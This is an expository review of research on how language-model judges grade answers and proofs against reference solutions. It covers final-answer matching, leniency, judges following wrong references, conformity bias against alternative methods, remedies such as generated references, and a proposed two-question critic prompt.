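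Xu then asked the judges, in a fresh context, whether the evidence had two sides. Two of them identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side, and they seldom reported a conflict where picking a side had been right. This gives some support to asking separate questions, because a single verdict may leave out something the model can identify when asked directly. But the rates depend on the dataset's labels, and nobody has independently checked how reliable its "conflicting" label is.

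### Matching only the final answer

In its simplest form, the first question is a yes-or-no question about whether the model's final answer matches the reference answer. Developers use this check to train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each answer that matches.

VerifyBench measures how well judges compare an answer with a reference. The judge is instructed to compare only the final results and to "not consider whether there are any errors in the process". It must also rely on the reference instead of solving the problem itself. Two answers count as the same if one can be transformed into the other. The solution that counts the sister's apples would therefore pass, by design.

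Yan and colleagues collected questions from 41 sources and answers from 22 models. At least two people labelled each answer, and a more experienced annotator settled disagreements. The main set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. A harder set has 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. Neither set includes proofs.

| Judge | Main set | Main set without the reference | Hard set |
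|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | not reported | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | not reported | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| math-verify, a program with fixed rules | 67.0% | not reported | 76.0% |

The reference clearly helps, since Qwen3-32B loses almost 17 points without it. The scores on the hard set need careful interpretation because 709 of its 1,000 answers are wrong. A judge that always said "no" would score 70.9%, and GPT-4o scores only slightly higher. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B are also at a disadvantage because they were among the five models whose disagreements determined which answers went into the set.

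Many errors come from equivalent answers that look different. Judges often reject a list of values in a different order or an unsimplified expression. GPT-4o judged 94.8% of numerical answers correctly overall, but only 87.1% of those with several values. For mathematical expressions, its accuracy was 90.2% overall and 78.1% for equations.

Programs with fixed rules have more trouble with this. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit of 226,000 responses that such programs had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and had usually been rejected because of a difference in language, formatting or notation. The audit also found a checker that wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

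Judges may rely on the final answer even when asked to assess the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted errors in 720 solutions. Errors that left the final answer correct barely changed how often three judges accepted the reasoning. When the researchers changed only the final answer, two of the judges, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, rejected far more solutions, while the third still accepted 71%.

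The researchers also carried the wrong value through the solution, so the working matched the wrong answer. More of the reasoning was false, but acceptance rose to 25% for V4-Flash and 54% for Qwen3.6. The judges seem to have detected the mismatch between the working and the answer more readily than the mathematical errors.

### Partial answers

An answer can agree with the reference and still say too little. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a model judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and accepted one that they rejected in 0.9%. The humans accepted 72% of the answers, so the judge rejected 15% of those, including some that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough.

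Under the definitions above, the reference supports a vague but true conclusion, such as "Leo has more than 10 apples". That verdict is accurate, but the answer may still be incomplete. One way to check is to ask whether the answer's conclusion also supports the reference's. If it does, the two are equivalent, and if not, the answer has left something out.

An answer can also go beyond the reference. If the answer concludes that Leo has 17 apples and that four are green, the reference may support the first claim and have no bearing on the second. A single verdict would hide this difference, so the critic has to judge the two claims separately.

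### Questions with a false premise

In a proof problem, the conclusion is the statement to be proved. A good proof and a bad one both end with it, so both get "supports" on the first question. An answer that rejects the statement gets "contradicts", though it may be correct if the statement is false.

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) describe in *QEDBENCH* how judges handled two problems of this kind. They gave 272 university-level proof problems to five models and had 48 experts mark the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven models marked the same proofs using marking schemes the experts had refined.

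The judges were generally too lenient. Experts gave 67.7% of the proofs a passing mark (at least 0.9), while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. A stricter marking scheme made little difference to the correlation between its marks and the experts', which was 0.69 with the first scheme and 0.67 with the stricter one.

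One of the two problems concerns minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the lowest total edge weight. It asks for a proof that a network has only one such tree if and only if two properties hold, but one direction of the claim is false. Some models gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 called one of these counterexamples valid but gave the solution 0.75 because the task was to prove the claim as stated. Gemini 3 Pro gave 0.9, calling the solver's insight "superior to the flawed problem statement" but deducting a little because the problem probably expected a proof.

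These are individual cases, so they don't show how often judges do this. The experts also didn't give full marks just for noticing that the statement was false. One gave GPT-5 Pro only 0.25 because, after recognizing this, it claimed that the second property alone was equivalent to having a single tree, which is also false. DeepSeek-V3 praised that same false claim in the solution it marked and took marks off for the correct refutation.

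The other problem asks for a proof of a false statement in algebra. Experts gave 0 and 0.25 to two solutions that claimed to prove it, and GPT-5.2 Pro gave both 0.9.

Gonzalez and colleagues' judges worked from marking schemes, but a reference solution could cause the same problem. If the reference gives a flawed proof of a false statement, it contradicts a correct refutation. The critic should report the contradiction without concluding that the refutation is wrong.

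### When the critic disagrees with the reference

The first question requires the critic to take the reference as given, but the critic may not do so when its own answer differs. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones, which caused the large drop for GPT-4o and the small drop for GPT-5 described earlier. The drop was largest when the answer under review matched the wrong reference. The judges only had to check that the two agreed, but they often rejected the answer anyway.

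The drop seems to come from the conflict between the reference and the judge's own knowledge. It almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues swapped in a wrong answer that the judge itself had given. Judges also followed a swapped reference more often on facts that change quickly, where their own knowledge is probably less firm.

Implausible replacement references lowered accuracy more than plausible ones. If the correct answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible replacement is another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, and a random one is somebody who never played football. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 22.0 points with plausible replacements and 48.7 with random ones. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced the drop with random replacements to 34.1 points. Asking the model to reason step by step increased that drop to 66.2 points, but slightly reduced the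 drop with plausible replacements.

Larger models weren't reliably better, but reasoning models did well. With random replacements on the same questions, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points and its reasoning version lost 13.8. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that stronger models could make the problem worse, but Lee and colleagues' result for GPT-5 suggests the opposite and is more direct evidence. *Task Matters* relies on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks, and its own check of grading covered 50 examples with GPT-4o.

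Judges can also follow a wrong reference too readily. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges on tool calls, in which a model runs software and must supply the right values, such as a date or an account number. The researchers changed only one value in the reference text, replacing it with a wrong one. On two of the three benchmarks, all four judges followed the change. They accepted correct values less often, by 11 to 54 points, and wrong values more often, by 11 to 51 points.

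The wrong values in those two benchmarks were mistakes that models had actually made. In the third, where the results were different, the researchers had produced the wrong values by a fixed rule, and the judges already rejected most of them without a reference. Together with Lee and colleagues' findings, this suggests that judges tend to follow a wrong reference when it is plausible and they have no firm belief about the answer. A wrong reference solution to a hard mathematics problem could easily meet both conditions. Yeadon and colleagues' judges, for example, often found fault with sound physics solutions after the prompt certified a false answer as correct.

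A prompt could have the critic assume the reference is correct when giving its verdict, and then report separately whether the reference might be wrong. The critic could then report a contradiction without having to call the answer wrong. The experiments above didn't test this suggestion.

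## Judges that treat a different method as an error

A critic given a reference solution sometimes marks an answer wrong because it uses a different method. That is justified only if the reference's method is the only correct one, which it seldom is. A conclusion that contradicts a sound reference is usually wrong, but a different method may be valid.

Suppose the reference for the apple problem says that half of 20 is 10, that 10 + 12 = 22, and that 22 − 5 = 17. Another answer works out a net gain of 7 from the bag and the pie, then adds it to 10, without mentioning 22. A critic comparing the two line by line finds a 7 that isn't in the reference and no 22, and may report an error in the line with the 7, even though nothing in the reference conflicts with that line.

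Critics also reject unfamiliar solutions when given no reference to compare them with. Li and colleagues give the example of a merchant who can buy $5,000 of jewelry, expected to rise 2.5%, or $8,000 of electronics, expected to rise 1.2%. The usual solution calculates profits of $125 and $96 and picks the jewelry. Another solution calculates how much the electronics would have to rise to match the jewelry's profit. The answer is about 1.56%, more than the expected 1.2%, so the merchant should buy the jewelry and make $125. Without a reference, GPT-4o accepted every step of the usual solution but marked the first two steps of the other one as calculation errors.

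These two faults need different remedies. A critic that rejects answers for not matching the reference might do better with a different reference, or with a prompt that asks a different question about it. A critic that rejects unfamiliar solutions might do better if it is given a reference. Running the same critic with and without a reference helps to tell the faults apart. Li and colleagues did this, although they call both faults conformity bias.

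### The same problems solved two ways

Li and colleagues took 200 problems from GSM8K, along with the solutions that the dataset provides, and needed a second correct solution to each. Simply asking a model for one mostly produced the same solution in other words. They therefore had GPT-4o work in three stages:

1. **Extract.** GPT-4o turns the conventional solution into a single mathematical expression.
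2. **Permute.** It rearranges the expression into an equivalent one, for example by taking out a common factor or changing the order.
3. **Explain.** It writes the new expression out in words, treating each pair of brackets as a step.

Li and colleagues evaluated the expressions and discarded any that gave the wrong value. They produced three candidates for each problem, and a graduate student in education chose the best one.

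In one problem, 100 people vote in an election. Candidate A gets 20% of the votes, B gets 50% more than A, and C gets the rest. The conventional solution counts 20 votes for A and 30 for B, which leaves 50 for C. It calculates C's total as 100 − (100 × 0.2 + (100 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.2 × 0.5)). GPT-4o rearranged this into 100 × (1 − (0.2 + 0.2 × (1 + 0.5))), which leads to a solution in fractions. B gets 1.5 times A's share, or 0.3 of the votes, so A and B together get 0.5 and C gets the other half.

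The next step was to plant errors in both sets of solutions. In one problem, each of 11 gusts of wind blows a leaf 5 feet forward, and after each gust the leaf swirls 2 feet back. The correct solution is 5 × 11 = 55, then 2 × 11 = 22, then 55 − 22 = 33. Li and colleagues illustrate their four types of error with it:

- A calculation error gives 5 × 11 as 50.
- A "reference error" misquotes the problem or an earlier step, here by using 10 gusts instead of 11. (The name has nothing to do with reference solutions.)
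- A missing step leaves out the calculation of 55 but uses the 55 anyway.
- A hallucination invents a fact, such as a last wind that blows the leaf another 10 feet.

In the first three examples, the final line is still 55 − 22 = 33, so a critic that compared only final answers would miss the error.

Each set contained 200 correct solutions and 800 flawed ones, four for each problem. The critics were a larger and a smaller model from each of five families. A critic succeeded on a flawed solution only if it named both the step with the error and the type of error, so it failed if it found the right step but called a reference error a calculation error. The prompt said that a problem may have more than one solution and that "any reasonable <solution> should be accepted".

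Without a reference, the five larger models scored 7.2 to 9.6 percentage points lower on the alternative solutions than on the conventional ones. Four of the five smaller models scored 3.5 to 8.8 points lower, and the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, scored very slightly higher. The instruction to accept any reasonable solution therefore didn't remove the bias. It may have reduced the bias, but Li and colleagues didn't test a prompt without the instruction.

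### How a reference changed the gap

Li and colleagues then repeated the test with a reference solution in the prompt. In one version, the reference was always the conventional solution. In the other, the reference used the same method as the solution under review, so each alternative solution was checked against a correct alternative solution. The table shows the percentage of solutions that the larger models judged correctly.

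| Critic | Conventional solutions, no reference | Conventional solutions, conventional reference | Alternative solutions, no reference | Alternative solutions, conventional reference | Alternative solutions, matching reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.9 | 75.5 | 43.4 | 53.3 | 73.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.9 | 84.0 | 52.7 | 59.4 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.2 | 85.3 | 55.6 | 67.7 | 83.7 |
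| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.3 | 77.5 | 37.2 | 48.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.3 | 59.3 | 38.8 | 43.5 | 60.8 |

The gap between conventional and alternative solutions grew to 15.8–28.7 points when the judges used the conventional reference for every solution. It shrank to 1.5–2.4 points when each solution had a matching reference, and Llama and Qwen then did slightly better on the alternatives.

In the table, all five models had higher overall accuracy on alternative solutions with the conventional reference than with none, by 9.0 points on average. Their accuracy on conventional solutions rose more, by 22.6 points, so the gap between the two kinds of solution widened. Among the smaller models, only Llama 3.1 8B got worse at judging alternatives, by 0.4 points.

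The reference also gave the critic unusual help with the conventional solutions, because Li and colleagues had made those solutions from it. Each was a copy of the reference, with an error planted in the flawed ones, so the critic could find the error by looking for where the two texts differed. Real students who use the conventional method still choose their own words and steps, so a reference would probably help a critic less with their work, and the gap would be smaller. The scores with matching references have the same problem.

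### False alarms and missed errors

The accuracy figures combine false alarms on correct solutions with failures to identify the error in flawed ones. The worry that judges treat a different method as an error mainly concerns false alarms, but only a fifth of the solutions in each set were correct.

A critic that accepted every correct conventional solution, rejected every correct alternative, and did equally well on the flawed solutions in both sets would have a gap of only 20 points. With the conventional reference, GPT-4o, Claude and Llama 70B all had wider gaps, so some of the difference must have come from flawed solutions. On those, the critic may have missed the planted error, named the wrong type, or flagged a sound step because the reference had nothing like it. The last of these would be the fault at issue here, but the published figures don't separate the three.

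For the same reason, the rise in accuracy on alternatives doesn't prove that false alarms fell. Suppose that, without a reference, a critic accepts 160 of the 200 correct alternatives and identifies the error in 350 of the 800 flawed ones, for an accuracy of 51%. With the conventional reference, it accepts only 120 of the correct ones but identifies the error in 450 of the flawed ones. Its accuracy rises to 57%, even though it rejects twice as many correct solutions. The study doesn't rule this out, but counting how many of the 200 correct alternatives each critic accepted, with and without the reference, would show whether false alarms fell.

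### Are the alternatives just unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues suggest that critics do worse on alternative solutions because they understand them less well. As a measure of this, they use how probable a model finds the text of a solution, given the question. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given everything before it. The score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

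score = (1/n) · [log p(s₁) + log p(s₂) + … + log p(sₙ)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the solution and p(sᵢ) is the probability of the i-th token given the question and the earlier tokens. A two-token solution with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 would get the same score as one with a probability of 0.25 for both tokens. Without the division by n, long solutions would score lower just for being long.

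They sorted the solutions into four groups by this score and found that critics were more accurate on the higher-scoring groups. Alternative solutions tended to score lower than conventional ones. They conclude from this that weaker understanding of the alternatives causes conformity bias.

The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Odd wording also lowers a solution's probability, and GPT-4o wrote the alternatives by translating brackets into sentences, which could easily produce odd wording. A better test would keep the method fixed and change only the wording. These probabilities aren't available for the commercial models, so Li and colleagues used the average scores from the open models instead. Those averages don't measure how familiar the solutions were to GPT-4o or Claude.

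The results with matching references also don't settle whether unfamiliarity is the main obstacle. A matching reference helped the larger models by an average of 30.3 points on alternative solutions and 22.6 points on conventional ones. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, the gap should be much larger, because conventional solutions are already familiar to the critics. Most of the gain was common to both kinds of solution, probably mainly because the critics could compare two nearly identical texts.

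### Generating a reference that fits the answer

A matching reference is not something a teacher usually has, since students can choose any method. Li and colleagues' remedy, which gives *Ask-Before-Detection* its name, has the model write one. It works in four parts:

1. **Separating the problem.** The model splits the problem into the facts it gives and the question it asks.
2. **Turning steps into questions.** The model summarizes what each step of the solution concludes, then writes a question that this conclusion would answer. The problem's own question always goes at the end of the list.
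3. **Answering the questions.** The model answers the list using the facts of the problem, without seeing the solution. Its answers become the reference.
4. **Grading.** The model compares the solution with this reference and reports any errors.

For the election solution in fractions, the first question would ask for the ratio of B's votes to A's. In Li and colleagues' illustration, the generated reference divides 30 votes by 20 to get 3/2. The solution got 1.5 by adding 1 and 0.5. The reference therefore has the same intermediate results as the solution but doesn't always reach them the same way.

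Ask-Before-Detection is close to SelfCheck, but it assembles a whole reference solution and gives it to an ordinary critic, whereas SelfCheck compares one step at a time.

The next table shows the larger models' accuracy on alternative solutions, with the gap between conventional and alternative solutions in brackets. "Reasoning first" means the prompt asks the critic to think step by step before giving its verdict.

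| Critic | Plain prompt | Reasoning first | Generated reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4 (9.5) | 59.3 (4.1) | 58.0 (9.1) | 61.4 (4.9) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.7 (6.3) | 57.0 (4.7) | 67.4 (5.2) | 69.5 (3.6) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.6 (9.6) | 58.1 (7.5) | 72.2 (3.8) | 68.8 (3.0) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2 (7.2) | 56.4 (7.6) | 57.1 (6.3) | 67.9 (4.0) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.8 (7.5) | 50.6 (6.8) | 43.0 (2.4) | 58.2 (2.0) |

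(Claude's gap with the plain prompt is 6.3 here and 7.2 in the earlier comparison because the paper gives two slightly different scores for it on conventional solutions.)

The generated reference made all five models more accurate on alternatives and narrowed every gap, although GPT-4o's barely changed. Li and colleagues write that it narrowed the gap more than reasoning first did in most advanced models, which is true of Gemini, Llama and Qwen. Reasoning first narrowed the gap more for GPT-4o and Claude, and it takes much less compute than generating a reference. Combining the two gave the best accuracy on alternatives for every model except Gemini.

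Among the smaller models, the generated reference widened the gap between accuracy on conventional solutions and accuracy on alternative ones for GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on alternatives rose from 18.4% to 37.8%, but its gap still grew from 8.8 to 11.0 points because its accuracy on conventional solutions rose even more. A student with an unusual solution is better off with GPT-4o mini when it has the reference, so minimizing the gap alone is a poor goal.

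On alternative solutions, a generated reference worked better than the conventional one for four of the five larger models, by 4.5 to 8.3 points, and half a point worse for Qwen. It still did far worse than the matching reference. GPT-4o scored 58.0% with a generated reference and 73.8% with a matching one. Some of that gap reflects the near-copies in the matching test, and some may come from mistakes in the generated references.

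Li and colleagues also planted two errors in each of 100 conventional and 100 alternative solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the first error in 31.3% of the solutions with the plain prompt and in 71.7% with a generated reference solution and reasoning before its verdict. This suggests that the remedy helps critics find errors in general, not just in solutions that use alternative methods.

All of these alternatives rearrange school arithmetic without using a different mathematical idea. A critic might be much worse at following a new idea than a regrouped sum, or it might recognize a well-known second method more easily than an odd regrouping.

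### What judges miss without a reference

Removing the reference solution would stop critics from insisting on its method, but it also makes them more lenient. Ma and colleagues tested six models as critics of olympiad proofs. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, all six gave marks that were too high on average, by between 0.9 and 2.6 points out of 7. Adding only a reference solution reduced the excess for every critic, from 0.92 to 0.48 for o3 but only from 2.58 to 2.45 for DeepSeek-R1. None of the six became too harsh on average, though an average could hide harsh marking of the few proofs that used another method.

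One example of this generosity is a proof that o3 wrote for a 2022 Putnam problem. As a critic given only the problem, o3 called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it a 7. When also given the reference solution and marking scheme, it noticed that a crucial inequality fails for some values and gave the proof a 1. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which these two versions of the critic disagreed most. In 80% of them, sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error.

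Their final design, ProofGrader, gives o3 the reference solution and the marking scheme, runs it five times, and takes the median mark. Its marks were off by 0.93 points on average. To test whether this was accurate enough to be useful, they had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 recent problems and had different critics pick the best proof for each problem. Experts gave ProofGrader's choices 4.14 points on average, compared with 2.48 for the choices of a critic that only labelled proofs "correct" or "incorrect". Picking the best proof every time would have scored 4.62. A critic given only the reference solution also chose better proofs than one given neither the solution nor the marking scheme.

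ProofGrader gave marks that were more than one point too low for 12.2% of proofs, and more than one point too high for 10.8%. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the worst cases and describe three common reasons for the low marks:

- The critic penalizes an abandoned first attempt. DeepSeek-R1 began one proof with incorrect equations, then started again and finished with a valid argument. Human graders marked the final argument, but ProofGrader counted the early errors against it.
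- It penalizes one error twice, by withholding the points for several steps and then also applying a deduction for a major error.
- It demands justification for trivial steps, or treats a small slip as fatal. In one geometry proof, o3 used a valid approach with coordinates but mislabelled a point, and ProofGrader treated everything that depended on the point as unproven.

None of these cases involves rejecting a method for being different. A low mark for a good answer is therefore not enough to show conformity bias, even if the answer uses another method. The critic's comments show that the geometry proof isn't an example of this bias, though it might look like one without them.

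Leniency also persists when the critic has a marking scheme. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* found that the main failure on its benchmark was marks that were too high. One model marked the same proof 16 times and gave it 7 every time, whereas the human mark was 5. In one reply, it noted an indexing error but dismissed it as "a minor typographical error". A critic can even be too generous towards other methods. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a judge credited a fragment as a complete alternative method.

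### Prompts that allow other methods

Ma and colleagues also tried to use the prompt to handle alternative methods. ProofGrader's instructions include an "alternative-approach policy", under which the critic should match each step of a different but valid proof to the part of the marking scheme that has the same logical role. The critic may not take marks off just because a proof uses different lemmas or a different order.

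Ma and colleagues compared this flexible prompt with a strict one that requires the critic to follow the marking scheme. o3's average error was 0.96 points with the flexible prompt and 1.10 with the strict one, which made its marks 0.3 points too low on average. But the strict prompt reduced the average error from 1.34 to 1.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 1.37 to 1.27 for o4-mini. They suggest that o3 can match alternative steps to the scheme reliably, while the other two models give too much credit when given the same freedom. That is plausible, but both were too generous to begin with, so any stricter instruction might have helped. The comparison doesn't separate proofs that use the reference's method from those that don't, so it can't show how either prompt affects conformity bias.

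Both prompts are in use elsewhere. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, has a judge prompt with the same policy on alternative approaches. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on how Nvidia trained a reasoning model, adopts the strict one. The strict prompt still describes the reference as "not necessarily the only valid solution", but requires the critic to follow the marking scheme.

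The marking scheme may also favour the reference solution's method. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write their schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts who reviewed them complained that they usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution. The experts contrasted one of these schemes with the competition's own, which gave partial credit for proving a weaker version of the required bound by any method. The scheme for the polynomial problem whose key lemma has two proofs gives 2 of its 7 points for a pigeonhole argument. A proof that doesn't need one has to earn those points with an equivalent step, which the critic must recognize as equivalent.

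### Rewarding conformity on purpose

Sometimes the user wants to measure similarity to the reference. In *AI University*, Faghih Shojaei, Gulati and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for a graduate engineering course on the finite element method, a technique for solving equations numerically. They trained a small Llama model to answer in the style of the course and wanted to know whether the training had worked.

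They gave GPT-4o the same 465 questions with two judging prompts. Each prompt showed the model's answers from before and after training, along with a reference answer labelled as the professor's. GPT-4o had actually written the reference answers from the textbook and lecture transcripts. The first prompt asked which answer was closer to the reference in key terms and wording, order of ideas and examples, but not whether either answer was correct. The second asked about accuracy, completeness and agreement with the professor's ideas and reasoning, "even if phrased differently or in a different order".

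| Verdict | Judged on wording, order and examples | Judged on accuracy, ideas and completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model is better | 8.4% | 26.9% |
| Trained model is better | 43.4% | 43.2% |
| Equally good | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| Neither | 45.4% | 20.9% |

The trained model won equally often with both prompts. The original model won more than three times as often when the judge ignored wording and order, and "neither" verdicts fell by more than half. Many answers that failed on wording and order were therefore acceptable on content.

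The first prompt suits its purpose, because an assistant for a particular course should use that course's terms and notation, but it would be useless as a test of correctness. If a prompt asks how well an answer "aligns with" or "matches" a reference without saying in what respect, the critic has to choose whether to judge the answer's terms and notation or its correctness.

### Evidence from newer models

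Li and colleagues' critics all date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with current models. The clearest recent report of the fault is *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). OpenAI's o3-mini marked 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in an undergraduate course, using the instructor's solution and a marking scheme. The model sometimes compared a student's proof directly with the instructor's solution and gave a lower mark if the approach was very different.

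They don't say how often this happened. When marking the quality of the solutions, o3-mini chose the same mark as the graduate teaching assistants 67% of the time, while the graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other 87% of the time. But o3-mini was also harsher about real mistakes and required students to write out steps that the course allowed them to skip. Either difference could account for much of the disagreement.

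Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions, with and without the official solution. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three people had marked them. When the prompt included the solution, it told the models to give credit for a correct alternative method "if it is clearly correct".

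The official solution made all five models more accurate. The error in their averaged marks fell from 12.7% of the available marks to 8.3%. The improvement came from catching wrong answers. The number of questions on which all five models gave full marks and the humans gave none fell from 13 to 2, but the number on which all five gave no marks and the humans gave full marks rose from 9 to 12.

The same pattern appears on a larger scale in the 652 answers that humans had marked as fully correct, where any error means the mark was too low. The average error was 7.9% without the solution and 8.4% with it, so the solution didn't help with correct answers and may have made the marking slightly worse.

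However, most of these low marks weren't for using a different method. Many of the questions were worth only one or two marks and left little room for an alternative method. The critics rejected 9.361 yards where the official answer was 9.4, and had trouble with rough estimates and with explanations in different words. Critics given the official solution were also instructed to be strict about what earns credit, and that instruction alone could explain the small rise in low marks.

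The same gap exists in law, where students often get credit for a defensible argument that reaches a different result from the examiner's. In *SoK*, a review of automatic marking for law exams, Nagl (2026) lists such alternative solutions among the areas where evidence that these systems work is scarcest.

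## The second question: does the reasoning differ, and what do the two replies mean together?

The first question comes from the SelfCheck prompt by Miao and colleagues, which tells the model to "compare the key points from both solutions step by step", but the verdict omits anything the model notices about the steps. The second question therefore asks whether the answer's reasoning differs from the reference's. No published study seems to have tested the two questions together, so the case for adding the second to SelfCheck rests on argument and on studies of related tasks.

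A school problem that *LLMs cannot spot math errors* uses as an example shows how the two replies combine. A space station consists of three identical cylinders with 72 rooms in total. Each cylinder has 12 bedrooms and 7 bathrooms, and the rest of its rooms are kitchens. How many kitchens does the station have? The reference solution takes three steps:

1. 72 ÷ 3 = 24 rooms in each cylinder
2. 24 − 12 − 7 = 5 kitchens in each cylinder
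3. 5 × 3 = 15 kitchens in total

### What counts as a difference

Any two solutions differ somehow unless one is a copy of the other, so the prompt needs to specify which differences the critic should report. The table lists five levels at which an answer can differ from the reference.

| Level | Example | Should the critic count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Each cylinder holds a third of the 72 rooms, which is 24," and so on | no |
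| Order | 24 − 7 − 12 = 5, taking away the bathrooms first | no |
| Size of steps | (72 ÷ 3 − 12 − 7) × 3 = 15, all in one line | no |
| Method | 3 × 12 = 36 bedrooms and 3 × 7 = 21 bathrooms, so 72 − 36 − 21 = 15 | yes |
| Premises | Twice 12 is 24, so each cylinder has 24 rooms. 24 − 12 − 7 = 5, and 5 × 3 = 15 | yes |

Changes in wording, order or step size usually don't change the argument. If the critic reported them, it would reply "differs" to almost every answer, so the reply would be useless.

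The line between order and method is less clear than the table suggests. Li and colleagues made their alternative solutions by factoring, distributing and reordering the conventional calculation, and the "method" example above uses distribution. The reference can be written as (72 ÷ 3 − 12 − 7) × 3. Multiplying each term in the brackets by 3 gives the answer's calculation, 72 − 36 − 21. A mathematician might call these the same calculation, but the answer includes the station's total numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which the reference does not, and leaves out the numbers of rooms and kitchens in one cylinder.

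That suggests counting the method as the same if the answer passes through the reference's main intermediate results, here 24 rooms and 5 kitchens per cylinder, and as different if it reaches its conclusion without them. An answer that first adds 12 and 7 to get 19 still uses the same method, because it also passes through 24 and 5. Someone still has to decide which intermediate results are the main ones, which may be hard in a long proof.

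Some answers use reasoning that only partly differs from the reference's. The student's answer in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* introduces an unknown x and takes six steps, and none of its intermediate results before the fourth step matches the reference's. Whether an x changes the method depends on how the student uses it. The equation 12 + 7 + x = 24 is the reference's subtraction in another notation. The equation 3 × (12 + 7 + x) = 72 gives 5 kitchens per cylinder without finding the 24 rooms, so part of the method is new. A label of "differs" or "same" doesn't capture this partial overlap, which is one reason to have the critic also identify where the difference begins.

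The "premises" example reaches 24, 5 and 15, as the reference does, but it gets the 24 by doubling the number of bedrooms and never uses the 72 rooms. If the station had 75 rooms, the correct answer would be 18, but this reasoning would still give 15. A critic that only looked for the reference's intermediate results would miss the fault, so the critic also has to compare the facts used to get each result.

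### Difference and error

An answer can reason differently from the reference and still be correct, as 72 − 36 − 21 = 15 is. Errors can also occur without a difference in reasoning. An answer can follow the reference for two lines and then contain an arithmetic mistake such as 5 × 3 = 18. It can also repeat a mistake in the reference, and the critic would then find no difference at all.

The reply about the reasoning therefore means little until one reads it next to the verdict on the conclusion. Together they give six combinations.

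| Verdict on the conclusion | Reasoning | Example | What to make of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| supports | same | 72 ÷ 3 = 24, 24 − 12 − 7 = 5, 5 × 3 = 15 | probably sound, if the reference is |
| supports | differs | 72 − 36 − 21 = 15, or 12 + 3 = 15 | right conclusion, but the steps need a check of their own |
| contradicts | same | 72 ÷ 3 = 24, 24 − 12 − 7 = 5, 5 × 3 = 18 | wrong, and comparing the lines will show where |
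| contradicts | differs | 72 − 12 − 7 = 53, or 72 − 36 − 21 = 16 | wrong unless the reference is, and the steps need a check of their own |
| unrelated | same | 72 ÷ 3 = 24 rooms in each cylinder, and then the answer breaks off | unfinished |
| unrelated | differs | 3 × 12 = 36 bedrooms, so with one bed in each the station sleeps 36 people | an answer to some other question |

The second row has two examples because both get the same replies to the two questions, although only one is valid. The other, 12 + 3 = 15, adds the bedrooms in one cylinder to the number of cylinders, which makes no sense. The replies therefore don't prove that an answer's reasoning is sound. Asking the two questions separately can still keep the critic from treating "differs" as "wrong", and can identify the answers whose steps need a closer look.

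The same thing happens when the reference contradicts the conclusion. A teacher would respond very differently to the answers 53 and 16, because 53 comes from treating the number of rooms in one cylinder as the total for the whole station, while 16 comes from a sound method with a mistake in the last subtraction.

An answer that contradicts the reference solution but uses the same reasoning can look odd. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), about generating the reasoning behind students' wrong answers, includes a problem about a saleswoman who sells a third of her vacuum cleaners, then 2 more, then half of what is left, and ends up with 5. The generated answer correctly works backwards to 12 ÷ 2 × 3 = 18. It then rejects this result and changes the calculation to 12 × 3 ÷ 2, which it wrongly evaluates as 36. This is the same calculation in a different order, so it also equals 18. "Contradicts,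 same" describes this answer well, since everything up to the last sentence agrees with a correct solution.

"Supports, same" is the most reassuring combination, but it can miss two errors that cancel out, as in 24 − 12 − 7 = 6 followed by 6 × 3 = 15. Both lines are false, even though the method matches the reference's and the final answer is right. To catch this, the critic can apply the question about conclusions to each line as well as to the final answer, which would show that the reference has 5 where the answer has 6. This only works when the two solutions follow the same steps. If an answer counts 36 bedrooms, for example, the reference has no corresponding line to compare it with.

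### When leaving something out is the error

Any valid argument is usually acceptable in mathematics, but a law examiner also marks the reasons, so leaving out the decisive provision may be an error even if the conclusion is right.

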